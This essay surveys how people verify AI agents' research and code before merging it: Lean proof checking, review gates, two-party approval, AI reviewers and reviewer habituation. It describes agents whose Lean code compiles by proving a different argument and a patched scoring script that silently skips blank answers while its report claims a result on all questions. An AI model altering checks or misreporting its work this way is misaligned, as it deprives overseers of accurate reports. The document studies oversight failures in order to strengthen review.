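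Written descriptions often leave out details that someone reproducing the work needs. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) checked 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers against the papers' text and found that only 45.4% were fully specified. A failed reproduction may therefore mean that the result is wrong or that the description is incomplete, so the gate should send the artifact back rather than reject it.

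Barnes also proposes a six-level scale, the PROOF Ladder, for rating how well researchers monitored their agents. It starts with version-controlled results that a person has verified and ends with a public archive whose analysis independent researchers have regenerated. He says the scale doesn't measure whether results are accurate. The false 80% could get quite a high rating if everyone regenerated it with the same script.

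### Proof checkers

Formal proof is the strongest check that a machine can make. A mathematician or an agent writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that every step follows from the axioms. A checked proof that 6 divides n³ − n covers every whole number n, including all those that nobody has tested.

Formal proof also saves reviewers a lot of reading, because they don't have to follow the proof or trust the agent that wrote it. They still have to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, and confirm that the proof adds no axioms of its own. They should also look for the keyword "sorry", which lets an author leave a step unproved in Lean.

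A proof checker doesn't verify that a formal theorem matches what its author meant. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, give examples of how the meaning can change. A translation might turn "odd" into "prime" and still compile. Lean also assigns the value zero to the greatest lower bound of an empty set of numbers, although in ordinary mathematics that set has no such bound. A formal theorem that the bound is less than five would therefore hold for an empty set, even though the written theorem would make no sense.

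#### A wrong proof that compiles

Agents can widen this gap when they translate a written proof into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, describe the usual loop, in which the agent revises its Lean code until it compiles. Nothing in the loop compares the Lean proof with the written one, so an agent that meets a mistake in the written proof can still get its code to compile by proving the theorem another way.

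One test used a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that compiled. The theorem is true, but the original written proof is still wrong.

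#### The Navier–Stokes paper

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI's paper argues that a solution can blow up in finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and that formalization and verification took another 17.

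Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with its Lean code and found that some intermediate steps differ. One lemma in the paper controls a function's derivatives up to order m by using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorems are weaker because they require derivatives up to order m + 5. The difference comes from an infinite sum whose terms shrink with the third power in the paper and the fourth power in the Lean code. Elsewhere, both a bound and the argument for it differ.

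Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. The mismatch does no harm if only the formal theorem merges into the trusted line. If the paper merges too, a mathematician may build on the lemma with m + 4, although the Lean code doesn't establish that version. A gate could merge the formal theorem first and keep the paper in the staging area until someone has read it.

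#### Why no program can close the gap

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. If they are right, no automatic translator can translate every text faithfully.

This result concerns the worst case, and a reader can still confirm that one short theorem says what its author meant. The author can also settle some ambiguities by saying which meaning she intended. A second model's agreement is weaker evidence, because both models may misread the text in the same way. Eigner and colleagues cite a 2026 project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean and left most of the checking of meaning to other AI systems. The translation contained many incorrectly formalized statements.

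### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in a public GitHub repository. They belong to 372 families, each containing the proofs, alternative methods and consequences of one result. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI acknowledged that verification varied and that proofs without a formal check might contain errors. That warning helps people who read the repository, but readers can easily miss it when someone cites a single manuscript.

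OpenAI had applied a stricter standard in August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The model formalized the argument for each of the ten results.

#### What outsiders found

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after their release, because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Mint reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The repository now holds 719 manuscripts and a record of the changes.

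Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release. This figure covers only the problems that somebody found and OpenAI acted on in the first days, so it isn't an estimate of the defect rate. Lean would have rejected a formal version of the argument with the wrong sign, but it would not have detected a bad citation.

Some of the manuscripts are also hard to judge. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out. A proof that an expert can't follow is difficult to build on, even if it is correct.

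The ten results from August each had a formal proof, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said at first that there had been no progress on the main result in these problems for at least a decade. A proof checker can't detect missing citations or earlier progress, because it doesn't compare a theorem with the literature.

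#### Publication before vetting

OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians before the October release and says it followed their advice to publish without waiting for people to verify or even understand everything (王, 2026, *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文*). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London supported this, arguing that people waste effort if they keep working on theorems that already have a proof. The group has not endorsed the findings, and its members call the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

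The repository meets the inspection condition for a staging area because anyone can read the files, but it fails the independence condition because no software stops a mathematician from relying on an unchecked manuscript. Two of the three withdrawn manuscripts used the faulty construction from the third before it had been checked.

### Human judgement

Some faults are visible only to someone who knows the subject. Suppose the exam group asks an agent whether a model understands the questions or has memorized them, and the agent measures accuracy only on reworded versions of the questions. The code runs and gives the same number when rerun. An expert would still reject the report, because it has no score on the original wording for comparison.

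A merge gate that checked only whether the code ran would accept an unsound result whose code ran. The best reviewer is often someone who has worked on the same question, though she may prefer answers that resemble her own.

Expert judgement is slow. Barnes writes that an agent can produce thousands of lines of working code in minutes, but that validating them can take days or weeks. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI presented a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and said that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Two recent proposals try to save this time by having machines do as much of the checking as possible, but they disagree about how much machines can do.

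### A staged review for research packages

Liu and colleagues want to replace the research paper with a package of files that software can check. It has one folder for claims and reasoning, one for code, one for raw results and one for the history of the project, including its dead ends. Each claim points to the experiment that supports it, and the experiment points to its results. The package then goes through three stages of review:

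| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A program checks that the files are complete and the links work; an agent then scores the argument without running any code | Minutes |
| Empirical | An agent reruns the most important claims on a small scale | Hours to days |
| Human | Reviewers judge significance, novelty and taste | Days to weeks |

In the first stage, the agent checks whether each claim has the right kind of evidence. A causal claim, for example, needs an experiment that isolates the cause. In the second stage, the agent receives the code and a description of the method but not the reported results, so it can't copy them. It tests whether the effect goes in the claimed direction, without requiring the exact numbers to match. It starts with the claims that most other claims depend on, and marks a claim as unverified if testing it would exceed the computing budget.

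The overnight report might well pass both stages. Its conclusion points to a results table that compares the two wordings, which is the right kind of evidence. In the empirical stage, the agent would run the patched script on a few hundred questions and find no drop, because the script would skip the blanks again. Hiding the reported 80% keeps the agent from copying it, but the code can still produce the same figure.

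The human reviewers would then have the last chance to catch the mistake, but Liu and colleagues treat verification as finished by that point. Someone still has to check what the agent's code measures.

Liu and colleagues report that agents answered 93.7% of questions correctly when they worked from these packages and 72.4% without them. Successful reproductions rose from 57.4% to 64.4%. These figures show that the format helps agents use research, but they don't measure how many defective packages the review would stop.

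### Trust, but verify, audit and attribute

Eigner and colleagues look in every field for a gap that Bastounis and colleagues found in mathematics. A tool checks a formal statement, a script or a simulation, but its verdict doesn't cover whether the thing it checked matches the written claim. In the overnight run, for example, the report makes a claim about all 10,000 questions, but the script measures accuracy only on the questions that the model answered.

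Their procedure has four stages:

1. A person states the claims and what would count as success, and the AI produces the result. For work that arrives in bulk, the procedure starts from the published claims.
2. Several tools check the claims. The list of claims is fixed beforehand, so that nobody can swap a claim for an easier one. The AI writes the input for each tool afresh from that list, then puts each input back into plain words for comparison with the claim.
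3. An audit looks for mismatches between the claims and what the tools checked. A person reviews how the AI read any ambiguous claims and decides what to do about each mismatch.
4. A report records which decisions came from the person and which from the AI, and the person accepts or rejects the verdicts.

The audit includes a test that would probably have exposed the overnight mistake. The auditor changes one assumption or piece of data that should affect the result, then runs the check again. If she removed the 500 questions with blank answers, a correct script's result would rise from 76% to 80%, but the patched script would give 80% both times, which would show that it never used those questions.

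Each claim then receives one of five verdicts: faithful, proof changed, statement changed, undecided or not proven. If several apply, the worst one counts. "Statement changed" is the worst, because readers would mistake the result for an answer to the original question. The overnight report would receive this verdict.

#### A trial on two claims

Eigner and colleagues tried the tool stage on two short claims. The first was that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n, and all three of their tools proved it. The second was that the maximum of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is true only if 0.37 is a rounded value.

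The software tested both readings, not just the easier one. Lean and the Wolfram Language, a system for symbolic mathematics, refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. The third tool, MATLAB, found the right value but couldn't prove that it was the maximum. A person would still have to say which reading the author meant.

The trial shows how the tools work together, but Eigner and colleagues did not run the audit on these claims. They also have not measured how many mismatches the procedure finds or how much human time it takes. The same AI writes the input for every tool, so it could make the same misreading three times.

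Despite these limits, their division of labour is safer than the staged review's, because a person decides whether the check addressed the claim. A group could also use both procedures, with Liu and colleagues' quick checks to return incomplete packages within minutes and the audit kept for claims that other work will depend on.

### How many defects escape

Every gate lets through some defective artifacts, called escapes, and blocks some sound ones. The following rates are invented to show how these two errors interact.

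Suppose agents submit 1,000 artifacts, of which 5% are defective, and the gate stops 80% of the defective artifacts and 10% of the sound ones. Of the 50 defective artifacts, it stops 40 and merges 10. Of the 950 sound ones, it stops 95 and merges 855. The trusted line gains 865 artifacts, of which 10, or about 1.2%, are defective.

In general, if d is the share of submissions that are defective, c the share of defects that the gate catches and f the share of sound artifacts that it stops, the defective share of what merges is

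d(1 − c) / [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

The next table keeps the same gate and changes only the defect rate:

| Defective among 1,000 submissions | Defects that escape | Sound artifacts stopped | Defective share of what merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 2 | 99 | 0.2% |
| 50 (5%) | 10 | 95 | 1.2% |
| 200 (20%) | 40 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 500 (50%) | 100 | 50 | 18.2% |

The same gate can therefore work well for careful submissions but let errors build up in the trusted line when submissions get worse. When defects are rare, reviewers will mostly be investigating false alarms. At a 1% defect rate, 99 of the 107 artifacts the gate stops are sound.

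Even a small share of defective artifacts matters when work builds on other work. If a new analysis relies on 20 merged artifacts, each with a 1.2% chance of being defective, the chance that at least one is defective is about 21%. This assumes the defects are independent. If several of the 20 came from the same faulty script, the defects would cluster, and the figure would be different.

A group can estimate its gate's catch rate by submitting artifacts with known defects, much as Eigner and colleagues suggest testing their procedure on claims whose correct verdicts are known. Planted defects tend to be the kind people already think of, so the estimate will probably be too high. Experts can re-examine a random sample of stopped artifacts to estimate the share of sound artifacts that the gate stops. The defect rate among submissions is the hardest to estimate because it requires a thorough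 check of a random sample of everything agents submit, including work that has already passed.

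## Two-party review and what counts as a second party

Two-party review is a rule that no artifact merges on one party's approval alone. A second reader may catch errors that the first overlooked. The rule also prevents one person or agent from merging something into the trusted line without anyone else's consent, whether through carelessness, bad faith, or an attacker's use of a stolen account.

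To catch errors, the second party must read closely and have different blind spots from the first party, but to prevent a unilateral merge, it must be outside the first party's control. If the researcher who ordered the overnight work starts a second agent to review it, that agent might notice that the patch skips blank answers. But it can't stop her from merging whatever she likes, because she can reword its instructions or restart it until it approves. A new colleague who knows little about scoring scripts would probably miss the blanks but could refuse to approve the merge.

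### The SLSA rule

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a community project that sets standards for protecting software from tampering. Its notes on a working sprint list two-party review as a new Level 4 for source code (SLSA, 2025).

Under SLSA's *Source* requirements, at least two "trusted persons" must agree to a change before it enters a protected branch. A trusted person is a human the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes, so no agent qualifies. Either one trusted person uploads the change and another reviews it, or two review it.

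If the overnight agent uploads its patch through the researcher's account, she counts as the uploader and one colleague has to review it. That colleague may be the only person who has read the patch. If the agent has its own account, the uploader is not a trusted person, so two people have to review the patch, and the researcher may be one of them. A simpler rule, that authors may not approve their own changes, fails in this second case because the agent is formally the author, so the researcher who prompted it could approve and merge the patch alone.

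Several of SLSA's other conditions suit research as well:

- Approval applies to the final revision. If the agent edits the patch during review, the reviewers have to look at the edits too.
- Approval applies to one context, such as one branch of one repository. By the same logic, a dataset that a group approved for internal comparisons would need another review before it became a public benchmark.
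- The platform must show reviewers clearly what accepting the change would do. For the cleaned dataset, that would include a list of the 400 questions that the agent removed.

SLSA lets an organization give a "trusted robot" a standing exception to two-party review when it merges changes. Its examples are Dependabot, which proposes updates to outside packages, and programs that move code between repositories. The exception requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An exception for a research agent would amount to an exception for the researcher, because her prompt determines what the agent writes. The agent might still formally meet SLSA's condition, since she can't edit the program that runs it.

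The rule does less to catch errors. It recommends that reviews cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code, so two people can comply without checking any numbers. Barnes's PROOF Ladder, which borrows heavily from SLSA, requires more of the second party at its top level, where independent researchers regenerate the analysis and sign statements that they have done so.

### Five candidates

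The table considers five possible second parties for the overnight run.

| Candidate | Would it catch errors? | Would it prevent a unilateral merge? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that did the work | Some, if it rechecks them | No |
| The person who prompted it | Many, if she reads closely, but fewer of those in her own instructions | It stops the agent from merging alone, but not her |
| A second agent of the same model | Some, but it shares blind spots with the first | Only if neither the first agent nor the person who prompted it controls it |
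| An agent of another model | Probably more | Only on the same condition |
| A colleague who reads only the summary | Only those that the summary reveals | On paper; in practice she relies on what the agent tells her |

The person who prompted the agent knows what she asked for, so she is well placed to notice if it answered a different question. But if she forgot to say how the script should count blanks, she may also overlook them when she reads the patch.

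Often only one person reviews a coding agent's work. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology examined 25,264 pull requests that coding agents produced on GitHub between May and July 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*. In 78.9% of them, a single developer both reviewed and fixed the agent's work. The share is close to 90% if it includes cases where one person reviewed the work and left it unchanged. The data don't show how often that person had also prompted the agent, though in small projects it must be common.

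Projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests with one reviewer and 80.3% of those with several people. The extra people may still have improved changes that would have merged anyway, and the study didn't track reverts or later bug fixes. Single reviewers also mostly handled new features, while groups mostly handled repairs.

A colleague who reads only the summary of the overnight report learns that accuracy was 80% on both wordings, but learns nothing about the blanks. Many software approvals rest on a review that is not much more thorough. O'Reilly, the technical publisher, describes Anthropic's remaining human review as deliberately small. For most pull requests, the reviewer skims for obvious problems and breaches of design principles, and assumes that other checks have established that the code works.

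A survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, suggests that partial understanding is common elsewhere. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. Yet 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system.

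In the same survey, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code the agents wrote. Many of these organizations must also use human reviewers, given the 82% above. As Kerner reports it, the 47% figure doesn't distinguish an agent that rechecks its own work from a separate agent running the same model. CodeRabbit has a commercial reason to draw attention to self-review, since it sells an alternative.

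Asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% of the respondents chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it. Making the requester accountable may encourage her to be careful, but it doesn't add a second reader.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share m of defects, and a defect escapes only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, the share that escapes is m². With m = 0.4, one reviewer lets through 40% of defects and two let through 16%.

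Reviewers who tend to miss the same defects do worse than this. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. For two events with the same probability m, the correlation is defined as

r = (P(both miss) − m²) / (m(1 − m))

Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = m² + r·m(1 − m)

The next table applies this to the 50 defective artifacts from the earlier example, with m = 0.4.

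| Correlation r | Both miss | Escapes out of 50 | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 8 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 11 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 14 | 30% |
| 0.75 | 34% | 17 | 15% |
| 1 | 40% | 20 | 0% |

At r = 0.5, a reviewer who catches 60% of all defects catches only 30% of those the first reviewer missed, so 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, of defects get past both. A less skilled but independent reviewer could be more useful. If that reviewer caught only 40% of defects, 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, would get past both.

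A correlation of zero is unrealistic even for two reviewers who never speak, because some defects are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose half the defects are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 70%. The average miss rate is still 40%. The defects that both reviewers miss make up 1% of the easy ones and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall, which gives a correlation of 0.375.

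Adding more agents that run the same model won't catch defects that the model can't detect. If a model never detects a quarter of all defects and randomly misses 20% of the rest, one review misses 40% of defects and two together miss 28%, as in the row for r = 0.5. Five reviews together still miss 25%, whereas five independent reviewers, each with a 40% miss rate, would miss about 1%.

More reviewers also mean more false alarms. If each of two independent reviewers wrongly objects to 10% of sound artifacts, and either objection blocks a merge, the gate stops 19% of those artifacts.

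### How much do models' errors overlap?

The programmer paddo (2026) objects in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that every AI reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude. He has other companies' models review changes that Claude has already reviewed, and he searched five weeks of logs to see what they found. In 45 of the 51 cases where a second model reviewed a change after Claude, it found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 cases it found a serious one. In one case, two models each noticed that the code could count a refund twice after a payment service timed out.

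These numbers can't be turned into a value for r. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, and 12 of the 29 reviews that found one were of the same pull request. Some code changed between the two reviews, so Claude had no chance to catch a few of the bugs. paddo points out these problems himself. He also doesn't report what a second Claude review of the same changes would have found, so his count has no comparison group.

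He compares models more directly on writing code. On one task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol did not follow the same instruction in four runs at four different effort settings. On another task, no model from any company succeeded. This suggests that changing models removes some repeated errors but not others, though a model may overlook different things when reviewing code than when writing it.

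Evidence from Anthropic suggests that two reviews by the same model don't always miss the same problems. According to @IT, one internal pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in one night. When the Claude Code team traced the places that the AI reviewer kept flagging, about 59% were in code that had been there since the first review. The reviewer had missed those problems earlier and found them on a later pass.

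Anthropic also tries to reduce overlap by giving each reviewing agent a narrow task. Clinton claims that such agents "do not share biases and blindspots", but he gives no measurements. Narrow tasks can help because an agent that checks only the code and one that checks only the data will each tend to catch what the other misses. Their misses could even be negatively correlated. But if two agents running the same model look at the line that skips blanks, both may consider it reasonable.

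Debate between agents has a mixed record too. Barnes cites studies suggesting that one agent with a good prompt does as well as several with a poor one. He would reserve debates for the hardest problems because of their cost.

### The Claude Code team's approval tiers

The Claude Code team has moved further from the SLSA rule than most published examples. In the team's own account, *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) writes that the aim is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and without more reverts or incidents. The team tracks how many human approvals each pull request gets and how long it waits for a person.

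@IT gives examples of the changes that the team's classifier puts in each tier:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal-only features, additions behind a switch | None, once the automated checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes; sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and system prompts (standing instructions to the model) | One |
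| High | The riskiest code and a few cases that always need two approvals | Two |

A second classifier can trigger a request for another person's review even where the tier doesn't require one. An open finding from Claude's bug or security review blocks the merge until someone fixes it or closes it with a reason. In the bug review, some agents look for bugs and others vote on whether each finding is real. The vote reduces false alarms, but it can't catch a bug that the first group missed.

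#### What remains of two-party review

The high tier still meets the basic SLSA condition, since two people approve. The medium tier meets it only if a colleague approves, because if the author's own approval counts, only one person has agreed to the change. Spargo reports in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* that organizations using Claude Ship can decide whether the developer who created a change counts towards the human approvals their policy requires.

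In the low tier, one person can prompt Claude to write a change, then merge it after Claude has reviewed it. With Claude Ship, a change can merge without a person touching it if GitHub's automatic merging is on and the policy allows it, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026).

Such changes still go through separate checks for errors, but the protection against unilateral merges now depends on software. That protection works only if the author can't alter the classifiers, the reviewing agents or their instructions, and if the classifiers recognize risky changes. If they label a high-risk change as low-risk, it skips both human approvals. The team doesn't yet have an automatic way to tighten approval requirements when reverts or incidents rise, and its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human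 approval.

These tiers would need different boundaries in research. The overnight patch changes only a few lines of an internal script, so a classifier built for products might rate it low-risk, but it affects every score the group computes. Research groups could sort artifacts by how much other work will depend on them, and require a second person to review anything that changes how the group measures results.

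### Do AI reviewers improve review?

AI reviewers produce more comments. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), which introduced its multi-agent reviewer to customers in March, reported that 54% of the company's own pull requests now received substantive comments, up from 16% before. The agents found something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. A review took about 20 minutes on average and generally cost $15–25.

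A comment doesn't always mean a defect was caught, however, and the announcement doesn't give the number of defects the agents missed. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, which suggests that false alarms are rare. That figure may understate false alarms when the author is also an agent because, according to @IT, agents tend to act on every remark, however minor.

Clinton comes closer to giving a catch rate, estimating that Anthropic's automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had all got past the checks in place at the time, so they were probably harder to find than average. Clinton doesn't give miss rates, so the following figures are only an illustration. If the earlier checks and the automated reviews each missed 40% of all defects, catching a third of the bugs the earlier checks missed would imply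 a correlation of about 0.44 between their misses.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 GitHub projects that moved from human reviewers to language models and then to agents. In two of the three ways that projects adopted AI reviewers, decisions came faster when agents took part, particularly when an agent began the review or several agents were involved. The faster decisions did not come with better review quality.

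The study reports associations and doesn't prove that agents caused the faster decisions, since projects may have sent them simpler changes. A carefully tuned reviewer might also do better. The Claude Code team, for example, tests its reviewer every day on pull requests that caused incidents or needed reverting, and measures the effect of each change to its prompts, tools or model. Still, a research group that adds an off-the-shelf AI reviewer is more likely to get quicker decisions than fewer defects that get past review.

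### Shadow mode and audits

Before relying on an AI reviewer's approvals, a group can test it in shadow mode, where it reviews real work but cannot approve it. At Anthropic, new reviewing agents post comments for people to approve until they have earned trust, according to Clinton. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes the company's similar advice to customers to start Claude Ship's approval agent in "observe-only mode", along with its warning that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

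If shadow mode uses people's decisions as the answer key, it can't reveal defects that the people miss too. Suppose again that there are 50 defects, and that the agent and the human reviewers each miss 40% of them. The agent would wrongly approve 20 defective artifacts. People would catch 12 of those if the misses are independent, but only 6 if the correlation is 0.5. The agent therefore looks better the more its misses overlap with those of the people it is meant to back up. Planted defects help because the group knows where they are even if nobody finds them.

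Once an agent can approve changes, people can audit a sample of its approvals. Anthropic logs the reasoning behind each automated approval, and people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes. This weighting is a sensible way to find serious mistakes, but it probably makes bad approvals more common in the sample than among all approvals. To estimate the overall share of bad approvals, auditors have to correct for the weighting or draw a separate random sample.

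Auditors find little in small samples when defects are rare. If 1.2% of approved artifacts are defective, a random sample of 50 has a 45% chance of containing at least one. If the auditor misses 40% of defects, the chance of finding one falls to 30%. Even with perfect auditors, a group would have to check about 300 approvals and find no defects before it could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%.

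An audit also comes after the merge, when other work may already depend on the artifact, so it can't serve as the second party for that artifact. It can show that an agent approves too much and deter people who might try to slip something past the agent.

### A second party for the overnight run

For the overnight artifacts, the researcher who prompted the agent could be one of the two people. The other should be a colleague whom she can't overrule and who has time to look at more than the report. Asking the colleague to "review the results" would probably not be enough, because the table looks reasonable. The colleague would be more likely to find the mistake by scoring 50 of the model's answers on the new wording by hand, including some blanks, before looking at the patch.

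An agent running a different model could do a larger version of the same check by writing a new scoring script from the group's written rules, without seeing the first agent's code. If its script counted blanks as wrong, it would get 76%, and the two people would know where to look. If the written rules don't mention blanks, both agents might skip them, and their agreement would be weak evidence. The colleague should settle how to score blanks before either number counts as confirmation.

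## Review backlogs and declining scrutiny

Scoring 50 answers by hand might take the colleague an hour. She can spare that for one overnight run, but a group that finds agents useful may soon have dozens running every night. If artifacts arrive faster than people can check them, either a queue builds up or reviewers spend less time on each one.

### How a backlog grows

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose agents submit 200 artifacts a week and reviewers check 120. The backlog of unreviewed artifacts grows by 80 a week and reaches 800 after ten weeks. If reviewers take the oldest first, an artifact submitted at that point waits almost seven weeks while they work through the 800 ahead of it.

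With a arrivals and s reviews a week, where a is larger than s, the position after t weeks is

backlog = (a − s)t

wait for a new arrival = (a − s)t / s

Neither the backlog nor the wait levels off. After a year the backlog is 4,160 artifacts and the wait is about 35 weeks. A special effort that clears 400 artifacts removes only five weeks of backlog growth.

Reviewers can make waits look shorter by taking the newest artifacts first. Most new work then gets a quick decision, but 80 of every 200 artifacts stay in the backlog and may never get one. If reviewers take the easiest artifacts first instead, the hard ones accumulate in the backlog.

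Waits also grow long when reviewers are busy almost all the time, even if they haven't reached their limit, because artifacts arrive in bursts and some take much longer to check than others. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, if a artifacts arrive per week and reviewers can handle s, the average time from submission to decision is 1/(s − a) weeks, provided a is less than s. If reviewers can handle 120 artifacts in a 40-hour week, the average is 40 minutes when 60 arrive, almost seven hours when 114 arrive, and the whole week when 119 arrive.

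A group that can't keep up with review can run fewer agents, find more reviewers or discard work that waits too long. Requiring review doesn't give reviewers more time to do it. OWASP, a software security foundation, and the Linux distribution Debian require human review of every pull request, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), but their volunteers still have limited time.

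### What faster reviewing costs

Now suppose the reviewers speed up to 200 artifacts a week without working longer. The backlog stops growing, but each artifact gets 60% of the time it got before. Suppose also that reviewers now catch 50% of defects, down from 80%, and that 5% of submissions are defective, as in the earlier example.

| | Careful review | Fast review |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts reviewed per week | 120 | 200 |
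| Defective ones among them | 6 | 10 |
| Share of defects caught | 80% | 50% |
| Defects that escape per week | 1.2 | 5 |

Escapes rise about fourfold, mostly because of the lower catch rate. If reviewers still caught 80% at the higher speed, only 2 defects a week would escape. To hold escapes at 1.2, they would have to catch 88%, a higher share than they caught at the slower speed. Anyone who tracks only the length of the queue will miss the rise in escapes and think the problem is solved.

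The fall to 50% is a guess, but the idea that faster review is less accurate predates coding agents. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) recounts an analysis by SmartBear, a company that sells code-review tools, of 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code at the network-equipment maker Cisco. The analysis found that reviewers catch far fewer defects once they read more than 200 to 400 lines in one sitting, or more than about 500 lines an hour. Within those limits, a 2,000-line change takes at least four hours to review, spread over at least five sittings.

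In the forum post *AI generated pull requests overwhelming, hard to review carefully*, a reviewer for ITK, a library for analysing medical images, reports generally avoiding pull requests that change thousands of lines, but says AI can produce an enormous number of them very quickly.

The Cisco limits are for people reading code line by line. They don't apply to someone checking a results table or a six-page report, or to a colleague scoring answers by hand.

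### Approval rates rise with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people become less careful as they review more agent-written code. It analyzes 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests in AIDev. This public dataset contains pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub from January to July 2025, in projects with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks).

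A review on GitHub can approve a change, request changes or simply comment. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest:

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

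The approval rate rose by 14.5 points and line comments fell by 22%. The median time from opening a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half.

Buenahora cites the same study but says approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Those figures are also in the paper, and compare the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's record. If approvals climb steadily, the two halves will differ less than the first and last tenths. The smaller increase is probably safer to quote because it uses all the reviews, while a tenth of the median reviewer's 17 reviews is only one or two. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and didn't change for 20%.

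#### The controls

Yu and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **Time:** Approvals could have risen because everyone changed over the months. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a model with both the date and the number of reviews so far. Experience predicted approval and the date hardly did.
- **Size:** Later changes could have been smaller and easier. The median size stayed about the same.
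- **One improving agent:** Among people who reviewed several agents' work, approvals rose by about nine points each for Codex, Copilot and Devin. They fell by ten for a fourth agent, Cursor, but that figure rests on only ten reviewers.
- **General leniency:** Reviewers could have become easier on everyone. In the same projects, approvals of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' changes rose.

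The last comparison makes general leniency unlikely, but the fall in approvals for people's own code also needs explaining. Developers may have started giving agents the easy tasks and keeping the hard ones, which would raise approvals for agents and lower them for people even if reviewers were as careful as before. The steady size of the changes doesn't rule this out, because a short change can be hard.

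Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the overall pattern: reviewers learned to trust the agents for good reason, a growing workload pushed them towards approval, or they fell into the habit of approving. They favour habit, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. In their view, someone with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely.

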